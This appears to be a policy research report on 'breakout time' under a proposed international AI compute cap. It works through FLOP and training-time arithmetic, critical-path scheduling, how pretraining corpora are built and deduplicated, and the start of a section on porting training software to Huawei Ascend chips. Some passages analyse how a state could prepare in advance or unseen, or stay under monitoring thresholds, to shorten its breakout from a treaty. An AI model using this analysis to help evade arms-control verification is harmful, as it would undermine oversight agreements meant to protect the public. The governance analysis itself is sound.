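# Data, software and post-training preparation in AI breakout time

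## Breakout time, and when a preparation step adds to it

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. If states adopted one, any of them could still leave it and train a forbidden model on chips it already owned. Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to leave the cap until it has such a model. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep that time at about a year.

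Nuclear breakout time covers only enrichment, not the design and assembly of the weapon, which a state can work on in advance. Estimates of AI breakout time are usually similar in that they count only chips and the arithmetic those chips can do. But a frontier model (one at or near the strongest of its day) also needs a very large body of prepared text, software that runs well on the available chips, and further training to make the raw model useful. Any of this work that a state finishes before it leaves the cap adds nothing to breakout time, however much of it there is.

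### What a compute cap limits

No state has yet agreed to a cap, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has published a full draft of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, for decades if necessary. It states its limits in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measures stocks of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

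| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any run above 10^22 FLOP but below those limits | Needs approval beforehand, and monitoring |
| Any run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Holding more than 16 H100e in one place or on one fast network | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

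Post-training has a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using these models and try only to stop large modifications.

Scher and colleagues set the main limit on training computation a little below that used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model trained exactly at the cap after three years would match one that needed 27 times as much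 computation when the cap began, which is why their draft also restricts research.

Laws already contain FLOP thresholds, but these trigger duties rather than prohibitions. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the two best known. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to run safety evaluations above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26 FLOP.

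### From FLOP to days

Two formulas turn a threshold into a date on the calendar. One estimates the computation that a training run needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word pieces that the model processes. For each token, every parameter requires about two operations on the way forward through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more on the way back, when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Llama 3.1-405B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Its training took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so by the formula it used about 15.6 trillion tokens.

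The other formula gives the length of the run:

pretraining time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and runs stop when something breaks.

MIRI's limit of 16 chips comes from this arithmetic. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could cross the reporting line but would take impractically long to reach the prohibited line. These figures assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 2×10^15 operations per second, while the draft defines an H100e by its speed on 16-bit numbers, 990 trillion operations per second. At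 that lower speed both times double, so anyone comparing two breakout estimates should first check which number format each one uses.

A large run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 165 days on 100,000 H100e, at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second each and 35% utilisation. The fleet delivers 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5×10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 5×10^26 / 3.5×10^19 = 1.43×10^7 seconds. The same fleet would finish smaller jobs much faster. The FLOP figures for named models below come from Rahman, who takes those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

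| Target | FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100e at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's prohibited line | 10^24 | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 26 hours |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1×10^25 | 7 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 13 days |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6×10^25 | 22 days |
| The large run above | 5×10^26 | 165 days |

A breakout time therefore means little without a stated target. A state with this fleet would violate the MIRI draft within a working day, but the resulting model would be weaker than ones already free to download. Training a model stronger than any that exists would take months. The worked timelines later in this report cover the length of real training runs, but the arithmetic already gives a minimum for the time from the start of pretraining.

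### The stages of making a model

Before pretraining can start, developers need a corpus, the filtered body of text, code and other data that the model will train on. They gather raw material, remove duplicates and junk, mix the rest in chosen proportions and split it into tokens. By the first formula, a model with one trillion active parameters and a budget of 5×10^26 FLOP trains on about 83 trillion tokens, possibly including repeats.

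They also need software. Developers write models and training code in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation (such as a matrix multiplication) on a particular chip. Nvidia's kernels are part of a software layer called CUDA, while Huawei's Ascend chips use a different layer, CANN. A developer who switches between the two needs a port, meaning training software rewritten and tuned for the new chip, and then a shakedown run, a trial on many chips to find faults before the real run. The port adds to breakout time because it takes time to make, and its quality also affects how long training takes by setting the utilisation. In the example above, a port that reached 20% utilisation instead of 35% would lengthen pretraining from 165 days to 289.

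Pretraining then produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token and can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. The training software saves a copy of the model at intervals, so a fault loses only the work since the last copy. In post-training, developers train the base model further on worked examples and human judgements of its answers, and use reinforcement learning to improve it on automatically scored tasks called RL environments. Finally, they evaluate the result. A state in a hurry might greatly shorten evaluation, but it would still want to know whether it had got the model it left the agreement to build.

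### How existing estimates treat the steps beyond chips

Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. They worry that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, they write, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. In both cases, they tie breakout time to hardware. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* also focuses on physical limits. It estimates that the United States could complete a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the compute of the largest model at the time of writing, if the government pooled private chips and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The analysis assumes ample money and political support, and mainly considers the limits set by power and hardware.

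Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, considers in more detail how a state might cheat. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario on 9 July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors first search for existing chips, and the group estimates that they could trace 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing Plan A*. A covert project would get its hardware from the chips they missed.

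In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project expects it to advance slowly, mainly because computation drives progress and the project has so little. The group also gives weight to the research methods that might leak to the project, which is part of why Plan A relies more on growth in computation than on better algorithms. The group calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess in *Additional research for Plan A*, and reports that many on the team had different intuitions about it.

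Half a million H100e would be a small share of a future world's chips, but at 35% utilisation they would finish the 5×10^26 FLOP run in 33 days. A project of that size would be far too small to match a frontier built on 100 million H100e. If it only had to exceed a cap set near the models of 2025 or 2026, pretraining could be the shortest part of the job, and a breakout time of several months would have to come mostly from other steps.

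*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by a leading country and a follower six months behind it, and estimates how long each would have to react if the other secretly resumed. It measures capability on a single index from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's index rises through its own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. It also rises through diffusion of the leader's methods, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. The model has no separate terms for data, software or post-training, so any difficulty they present is included in the productivity of research.

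Chips keep accumulating during the pause, with total compute doubling every six months in Gan's calibration, so a follower that cheats later starts from the same capability with more hardware. The time it needs to catch up with the frozen leader, which is the closest thing in the model to a breakout time, falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. The decline is a result of the model, but the initial 12 months is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

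Gan's best-known number, 6.89 months, is easy to misread as a breakout time. It is the shortest response window at which both countries would still choose to keep and pay for the agreement. The derivation is short:

- Each country's payoff is 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race.
- Cheating stops being attractive when inspectors make findings at a monthly rate of at least 0.383 divided by the window in months. The 0.383 is the logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0).
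- Monitoring costs each country 27 units for every unit of that rate, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 units more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month.
- The two limits meet at a window of 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, which is 6.89 months.

Catch-up time drops below that value 18.9 months into the pause, after which the agreement is no longer worthwhile. Gan presents the payoffs as illustrative and says the values behind them are not based on evidence. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day.

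In this model, if the responding country needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Preparation would have the opposite effect, because it would delay the start of the cheater's research. By interpolation between Gan's published values, one month of unavoidable preparation would keep the agreement worthwhile until roughly month 22, provided that inspectors could detect the preparation as easily as the research. Preparation that a state had completed earlier, or could carry out unseen, would give the other side no extra time.

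The parties can also start from the breakout time they want and work out the cap that would deliver it. A September 2026 proposal for a pause sets a target of two to three years, measured to AI that can improve itself unaided or help people carry out biological attacks. The reason given for so wide a margin is that institutions need about a year to react, and a forecast of AI progress could easily be wrong by a factor of three. With an error that large, a planned three years would still leave institutions the year they need, but a planned one year would leave only four months, which may not be survivable. The proposal would reach the target through fewer chips or a lower permitted level of capability. This could go as far as deleting the weights of the strongest models, because existing models help researchers build the next ones.

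The two-year target is very hard to meet by limiting chips alone. For the 5×10^26 FLOP run to last two years at 35% utilisation, a state could hold no more than about 23,000 H100e, less than a twentieth of Plan A's covert project. With a larger stock the run would finish sooner, and the remaining time would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously the other stages of making a model.

### Critical path and slack

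Whether a preparation step adds to breakout time depends on the order of work. Pretraining cannot start until the corpus and the software are both ready. Post-training needs the base model and the RL environments, which developers can build before the base model exists. Evaluation comes last. The table lists these dependencies with durations. The 165 days for pretraining come from the calculation above, and the other figures are invented to show the method.

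| Step | Cannot start until | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | the decision | 90 |
| Port and shakedown run | the decision | 120 |
| RL environments | the decision | 200 |
| Pretraining | corpus and software are ready | 165 |
| Post-training | base model and RL environments are ready | 45 |
| Evaluation | post-training ends | 15 |

A state that started everything on the day of its decision would finish on day 345. The port takes 120 days, pretraining ends on day 285, and post-training and evaluation take another 60 days. These steps form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, so a delay to any of them delays the model. The other steps have slack, meaning they can run late without delaying the model. The corpus could be 30 days late, and the RL environments could be 85 days late, even though they take longer than anything else in the table.

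A step's slack depends on the rest of the schedule. If the state had cut the port from 120 days to 60, the model would have arrived only 30 days sooner, because pretraining would then have had to wait for the corpus. If the corpus and software had both been ready on the day of the decision, pretraining would have ended on day 165, but the RL environments would not have been done until day 200. The environments, which had 85 days of slack in the original schedule, would then have delayed the model by 35 days, to day 260.

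More chips have the same effect. With 500,000 H100e, pretraining takes 33 days instead of 165, but an unprepared state would save only 85 of those 132 days, because the RL environments would again delay it until day 200. Beyond some fleet size, extra chips save almost no time, and the preparatory steps determine how long breakout takes. With a small fleet, pretraining takes so long that nearly everything else can be done alongside it.

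### Effort and elapsed time

People usually describe how hard a step is by the effort it takes, such as engineer-years, processor-hours or money. Breakout time depends on elapsed time, which can be very different. A port that takes 3,000 engineer-days might occupy 100 engineers for a month if the work divided cleanly, but it rarely does. Some engineers cannot test their part until others have finished theirs, and some faults appear only when the whole system runs. Filtering a corpus is much easier to divide because separate machines can work on separate files. Pretraining, by contrast, takes months of waiting while a small crew monitors it.

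Before deciding to break out, a state can prepare at whatever pace it likes. A step that would take a year in a rush adds nothing to breakout time if a modest team has already done it over the previous three years. Evidence that a step is expensive, or that only a few firms have managed it, helps show which states could prepare, but is much less useful for estimating how long a prepared state would need.

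### Three tests for a preparation step

Three questions settle how much a given step contributes.

A preparation step adds to breakout time if the state cannot finish it before deciding to break out. The state can collect text and write kernels beforehand because neither requires a forbidden model. The long pretraining run involves one, more or less by definition, so it adds to breakout time whatever the state does beforehand. Some steps can be split. For example, a state can write and check RL environments early, but it cannot run post-training on a base model that it does not have. Only the part that has to wait adds to breakout time.

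A state can prepare data and software in advance, but both can go out of date in storage. A finished corpus ages slowly as new text appears and filtering improves, though an old corpus can still train a model. Software can go out of date faster, because a port tuned for one generation of chip may run badly on the next, and the engineers who understood it may have left. The state would rarely have to start again, but updating the work adds to breakout time. It can keep that delay short by maintaining the work in the meantime, which requires a standing programme that others might notice.

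A state may not be able to prove that its software works without the full fleet of chips, because some faults show up on a single chip but others come with scale. If one chip failed on average every 50,000 hours, a cluster of 1,000 would see a failure about every two days and a cluster of 100,000 every half hour. Software that recovers well enough from a failure every two days may not cope with one every half hour. The MIRI thresholds would also limit how long a state could test at full size. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100e reach 10^22 FLOP in under five minutes and 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, so a state could not legally rehearse a long run on all of them, even with approval.

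A step that passes all three tests adds nothing to the breakout time of a state that has prepared it. If a state cannot finish a step early and the step lies on the critical path, a delay is close to certain. An unproven step adds a risk of delay. For example, a 30% chance of a fault that would delay the run by 60 days gives an average delay of 18 days, but in most cases the run works and there is no delay. Inspectors who need to respond in time have to plan for no delay rather than the average.

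## Assembling and filtering the pretraining corpus

The corpus is the easiest non-chip input to prepare early. Several groups have published both a corpus and the code that built it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, describing the steps in enough detail for another team to repeat them. It covers the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that releases its data and training software along with its models.

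### From web page to token

Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly copies a large part of the public web and lets anyone download the copies. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its crawls, dated from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. They also ran their own crawler, which gathered 238 million academic PDFs, of which 108 million remained after cleaning. They then added code, mathematics pages and Wikipedia. Their finished pool holds 9.3 trillion tokens, including 8.1 trillion from web pages, about 1 trillion from the PDFs and 0.14 trillion from code.

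Developers can also buy text. Arcee, an American company, obtained more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens for its Trinity Large model from an outside data company (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Even a large crawl misses some useful text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the developer's raw corpus lacked 41% of the useful factual pages among the top five search results, and that its filters had removed another 24%. The developer then doubled the raw corpus, which took much more storage and ordinary processing power.

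A crawl stores pages as HTML, which includes menus and formatting, so the next program extracts the readable text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a web corpus built at Nvidia, compared two extractors on 13 crawls. After the same filtering, the first extractor yielded 994 billion tokens and the second 1,380 billion. The amount of text that a classifier rated as high quality was 80 billion tokens with the first and 104 billion with the second.

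Simple rules then discard most of the pages. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages that came from blocked addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols, or repeated themselves. The length rule alone removed 40% of all documents. A small language-identification program removed another 2.4% that did not look English. Developers working in a less common language keep far less. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024) reports that about 0.5% of crawl data survived filtering for Traditional Chinese.

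Three quarters of the pages that passed the filtering rules for Olmo 3 were copies or near-copies of other pages. Exact copies are easy to find, because software can compute a short numerical fingerprint (a hash) of each page and drop any page whose hash matches an earlier page's. Finding near-copies takes a method called MinHash.

Suppose two websites publish the same 504-word licence agreement, each with its own company's name in ten places. The software splits each page into 500 overlapping runs of five words. Each name appears in five runs, so the pages share 450 runs and each has 50 of its own. Their similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs across both pages, which is 450 ÷ 550, or 0.82.

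The 12.8 billion pages make about 8×10^19 pairs, too many to count shared runs for each, so MinHash estimates the similarity instead. A hash function turns each run into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of the 550 runs. If it comes from one of the 450 shared runs, both pages keep the same number, and otherwise they keep different ones. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity, 0.82. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each page a short list of numbers to compare instead of its text.

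Ettinger and colleagues used 26 groups of 11 such numbers and treated two pages as possible duplicates if all 11 matched in at least one group. A pair with similarity s is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − s^11)^26, which is 95% for the two licence pages and about 1% for a pair with a similarity of 0.5. They checked the flagged pages more closely and kept the most recent copy. Finally, they removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as standard footers. This cut 14% of the text but removed few whole pages.

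| Stage, Olmo 3 web text | Documents left (billions) | Kept from previous stage | Kept from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 | – | 100% |
| Rules and English check | 38.7 | 15% | 15% |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 | 33% | 5.1% |
| Near-copies removed (MinHash) | 9.8 | 77% | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 | 99% | 3.8% |
| Documents in the final training mix | 3.15 | 33% | 1.2% |

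Developers disagree about how widely to search for duplicates. FineWeb, an open corpus from Hugging Face, shrank from about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering to 15 trillion in its final form. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing near-copies across all 96 crawls at once improved the trained model only a little, partly because the pages that survived in the last crawl were worse than the ones removed. FineWeb therefore removes near-copies only within each crawl. Su and colleagues estimate that this kind of partial search leaves around 80% near-duplicates in two popular corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, *DataComp-LM*, 2024). This means the advertised size of an open corpus can be several times the amount of distinct text in it.

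Rules cannot distinguish a clear explanation from dull filler, so developers typically have a large language model grade a sample of pages and train a small, fast classifier to predict the grades. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM used classifiers to remove about 90% of their text. On one crawl, only 10% of the pages that either classifier rated highly were rated highly by both. Su and colleagues scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest score. This raised the share of text rated highly to 25%, compared with 14% for the single classifier that rated the most text highly, and models trained on the larger selection did at least as well on average.

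Benchmark questions and their answers also circulate on the web, so a model may have trained on them before it is tested. Some developers search the corpus for these questions and delete them. Su and colleagues did not, because developers have not settled on a method. They also point out that in Li and colleagues' experiments, scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose after the deletions. A state in a hurry could skip this step without weakening its model, but its test results would be a less reliable measure of the model's abilities.

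Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They trained many tiny models, each on a different random mixture of topics, and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture. They then searched for the best mixture that would fill 6 trillion tokens. Within each topic, they dropped the worst 40% of pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Some sources arrived late, so they froze the existing mixture, treated it as a single source and searched again over the new material only.

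Finally, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Sirovatka and colleagues built a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens from a sample of about 10 billion. They had to fix it before their multilingual corpus was complete, which they say is why it handles Chinese, Japanese and Korean less efficiently. A developer can add text to a corpus after pretraining has started but cannot practically change the tokeniser.

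### The size of the task

Recent Chinese models were trained on about 34 to 35 trillion tokens, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Software normally stores each token in 4 bytes, because two bytes are too few for a vocabulary of 200,000, so 35 trillion tokens fill 140 terabytes. That fits on seven 20-terabyte hard drives, and a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in 31 hours. Plain text takes up about the same space, at 4.5 bytes per token in the Olmo 3 web pool. The raw crawls take up several petabytes, but developers can process them in batches and keep only the text.

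Token counts measure text only approximately, because tokenisers differ. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run of 12.5 trillion tokens, and the same text would have been more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenisers in its comparison.

Open corpora contain fewer than 35 trillion tokens after deduplication, but developers train on the same text more than once. A state could reach 35 trillion by training on the Olmo 3 pool an average of 3.8 times. Su and colleagues cite evidence that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes, so 35 trillion tokens is roughly the limit for this pool. The 5×10^26 FLOP run described earlier, with one trillion active parameters and 83 trillion tokens, would need nine passes. To avoid that, the state would have to add other languages, more sources or machine-written text, or train a larger model on fewer tokens. The same computation would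 train a model with about 2.4 trillion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens.

Filtering takes little processor time. Ettinger and colleagues used about 1,030 hours of large cloud server time, costing roughly $11,300, to run the rules, the English check and the quality classifiers over all 252.6 billion documents. A hundred such servers would finish in half a day. Text extraction, duplicate removal and PDF conversion add to this total, but much of that work can also be divided among machines. The Olmo 3 contributor list credits 19 people with gathering or curating the base model's data, many of whom also had other duties. *Nemotron-CC* has nine authors. DCLM, which was also a research benchmark for comparing filtering methods, involved people from 23 institutions.

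### The argument that data never delays a breakout

A state can finish its pretraining corpus years before it leaves the cap, without using the AI chips that an agreement restricts, if it can obtain the sources and filter them on ordinary processors, and if the finished corpus stays usable until the state needs it.

The sources are available today. An agreement might close some of them, for example by asking Common Crawl to stop publishing or by blocking sales of text to certain states. This would do more to stop a state's corpus from growing than to deprive the state of one, because the agreement could not recall copies already downloaded, and the drives holding a full corpus fit in a suitcase. States can also keep their own archives. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from Portugal's national web archive, in which 5.4 billion raw records yielded 41 billion tokens of European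 Portuguese. That is only a thousandth of a frontier corpus, but a country with a large domestic web could collect far more, and its government could require companies to hand over text that outside crawlers do not reach.

Ordinary processors do most of the filtering, but the best methods also use AI chips in three places, one of which is the classifier. The AliceAI developer found that a classifier with 8 billion parameters picked out valuable pages that one with 0.5 billion had rejected. Running the larger classifier over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developer first removed most pages with filters that need less compute, which cut the GPU-hours more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant pages. On the 100,000 H100e fleet used as an example earlier, even the full 200,000 GPU-hours of work would take about two hours. On 16 H100s, the most that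 the MIRI draft would allow outside declared facilities, the reduced workload would take up to 52 days.

Searching for the best mixture also requires training models, which a cap limits, but these models are tiny. Ettinger and colleagues used about five trial models per category of text, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. By the formula for training computation, each model takes 5.4×10^17 FLOP. Covering 24 topics would therefore take 120 models and about 6.5×10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the amount at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. A single H100 at 35% utilisation would finish in about two days.

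Models this small score no better than chance on many maths and coding tests, so Ettinger and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the correct answer instead of whether it answered correctly. They confirmed the chosen mixture on models with one billion parameters, but it may not be the best for a model a thousand times larger. Larger trials would be more convincing but easier to detect. Su and colleagues compared corpora by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes 4.8×10^22 FLOP per model. Under the MIRI draft, each of those runs would need approval and monitoring.

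Synthetic data requires the most computing power. A language model writes new text or, more often, rewrites web pages as clean articles, questions and answers, or worked problems. Rewriting lets a developer train on new wording instead of repeating the same pages. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company that sells training data, describes a "data wall" beyond which good web text becomes too scarce, and reports that developers have used substantial computing power for rewriting.

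Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, produced 486 billion rewritten tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours, or 33 million tokens per chip-hour. At that rate, the 8 trillion synthetic tokens in Trinity Large's corpus would take about 240,000 chip-hours, which is ten days on 1,000 H100s or two and a half hours on 100,000. Experiments also take compute. *It's All Training* (2026) reports 16,044 H100-hours for a fully synthetic corpus, of which the final version took 6,145. The corpus's developers also used an outside company's frontier model to produce training examples for their own text generators, and a state might lose access to such a model. In small-scale tests in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), making the data took 27% of all GPU time for a model with 400 million parameters and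 19% for one with 1.1 billion.

These chip-hours need not delay a breakout. The limits in the MIRI draft apply to training, while rewriting text only requires running an existing model, and a small one is enough. Niklaus and colleagues tried rewriting models from 135 million to 27 billion parameters and found little or no benefit from using one larger than about one billion, although the largest model they trained on the rewritten text had 6.2 billion parameters. A state could therefore make synthetic data openly before it exceeded the cap. If it waited, it could use chips that would otherwise be idle while engineers finished the training software.

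### How a stored corpus ages

Old text seems to matter less than one might expect. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, was trained on web pages from no later than December 2024, arXiv papers from no later than April 2023 and a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. A model trained on a corpus several years old would lack knowledge of recent events and programming tools, which would matter more to a state using it as a coding assistant than to one using it for mathematics. The model could look up some of this with a search tool.

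Adding recent text to an existing corpus takes little work, because the old text needs little new processing. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish corpus that starts from an existing collection and adds only the recent monthly crawls it lacks. The software uses each crawl's index to download only the Turkish pages, removes duplicates within the month, and then removes pages that match the accumulated corpus. A state that did this every month would never have more than a few weeks of new text to process.

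Improved filtering can make a bigger difference. Li and colleagues published DCLM in June 2024. Six months later, Su and colleagues reported a better selection, also drawn from Common Crawl, that raised a model's MMLU score by 5.6 points over DCLM for the same training computation. A state could have applied the new classifiers in days and captured that gain, but only if it had kept the text from before its quality filters as well as its final corpus. Storing that text requires more disks but still costs far less than collecting it again.

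### What a state gives up by using a public corpus

Su and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much data quality matters at a fixed amount of computation. They trained five models of 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens each. Every model got 27% of its tokens from the same code, papers, books and other sources, and the other 73% from the web corpus under test. They scored the models on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU.

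| Web corpus | Total tokens (trillions) | Distinct web tokens (trillions) | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, looser filter | 5.4 | 1.1 | 42.4 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 3.8 | 1.0 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 6.3 | 4.4 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The gap between the worst and best of these public corpora is nearly 17 points on MMLU, so a state that picked carelessly would lose much more than one that picked well. Synthetic text explains only part of the gains. Su and colleagues raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7 by replacing half of the repeated high-quality pages with rewritten versions, and from 52.5 to 54.0 by rewriting low-quality pages. They did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate.

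Niklaus and colleagues found a similar pattern at a smaller scale. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on ordinary web text from DCLM scored 13.8, while those trained on an even mix of good web text and pages rewritten as maths problems scored 15.3. All the scores are low because the models are small, and the comparison provides little evidence about very long runs.

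There is less evidence on how public corpora compare with the private ones that leading developers use, which is what a state most wants to know. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from a private corpus. Their model scored 70.3 on MMLU to Llama's 65.3, but averaged only half a point higher across all ten tests. The two models also differed in ways other than data.

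Olmo 3's strongest 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, whose corpus is private. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Olmo model scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9) but lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3) and coding problems (83.3 against 90.2). An unknown part of each difference comes from post-training. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, whose developers do not publish their corpora.

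A worse corpus makes the resulting model weaker, or forces the state to train for longer to reach the same level, but it does not delay the start of pretraining. If a public corpus meant 20% more computation, for instance, the 165-day run would take 198 days, and the extra 33 days would count as chip time rather than data preparation time.

### How long a state starting from nothing would need

The quickest route is to download existing corpora. Motif 3's pretraining data includes every public component of Nvidia's Nemotron pretraining collection. A state could copy several such corpora in a few days, remove pages duplicated across them, fit a tokeniser and save the tokenised text in the format its training software reads. A competent team would probably need one to three weeks for the whole process if it uses data mixtures that others have tested.

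Building a corpus from raw crawls takes longer because people have to inspect samples, adjust filters and run trials, and each round depends on the last. Olmo 3 gives a rough upper limit on the time needed. Its newest web pages date from December 2024, and its 32-billion-parameter model dates from November 2025, after about 56 days of training and evaluation. That leaves at most nine months between the last crawl and the start of training, during which the team also wrote new software for removing duplicates and developed the model. A state that reused the published tools could probably build a corpus in two to four months. Matching the best private corpora might take a year or more, and the state would have no public target to measure its progress against.

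Even an unprepared state could start training before all of this is done, because only the tokeniser and the first few trillion tokens have to be ready on the first day. The 5×10^26 FLOP run uses 83 trillion tokens over 165 days, or about half a trillion a day, so a public pool the size of Olmo 3's would last for more than two weeks before the run had to repeat anything. Developers already change the data while a model trains. Sirovatka and colleagues switched mixtures at several points, and the Motif 3 run adjusted the shares of its sources continuously. Ettinger and colleagues kept their most concentrated maths, code and question-answering text for a final stage of 100 billion tokens, and a state could still be preparing text for such a stage months into the run.

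The claim that data would never delay a breakout is therefore slightly too strong. Data would cause a delay of months only if a state had its software ready, insisted on building its own corpus from nothing, and refused to start on public text in the meantime. A shorter delay is more likely if the state has a very large fleet. With 500,000 H100e, the run would use 2.5 trillion tokens a day and finish in 33 days, too soon for most improvements to the corpus to reach the model. A state that had neglected its data would then have to accept a weaker model or wait a few weeks or months.

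## Porting the training software to chips not made by Nvidia

Training software, unlike a training corpus, depends on the chips that run it. Most developers write theirs for Nvidia chips, so a state that holds mainly Chinese chips needs to port the software to them, and the ported version has to run fast as well as correctly.

### The layers under a training script

A developer writes a training script in Python, and several layers of software turn it into work for the chip. *Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matches the main layers of Nvidia's software with those for Huawei's Ascend chips. It also describes Hermes, a system that Huawei and several Chinese universities developed to find out why training runs slowly on Ascend.

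| Layer, from the bottom up | What it does | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and runtime | Controls the chip and gives it tasks | Nvidia driver, CUDA runtime | Ascend driver, CANN runtime |
| Kernels | Carry out single operations | CUDA libraries such as cuDNN | CANN operator library |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Framework | Expresses the model and calls the kernels | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu, or MindSpore |
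| Large-model training library | Divides a model among many chips | Megatron-LM | MindSpeed LLM |

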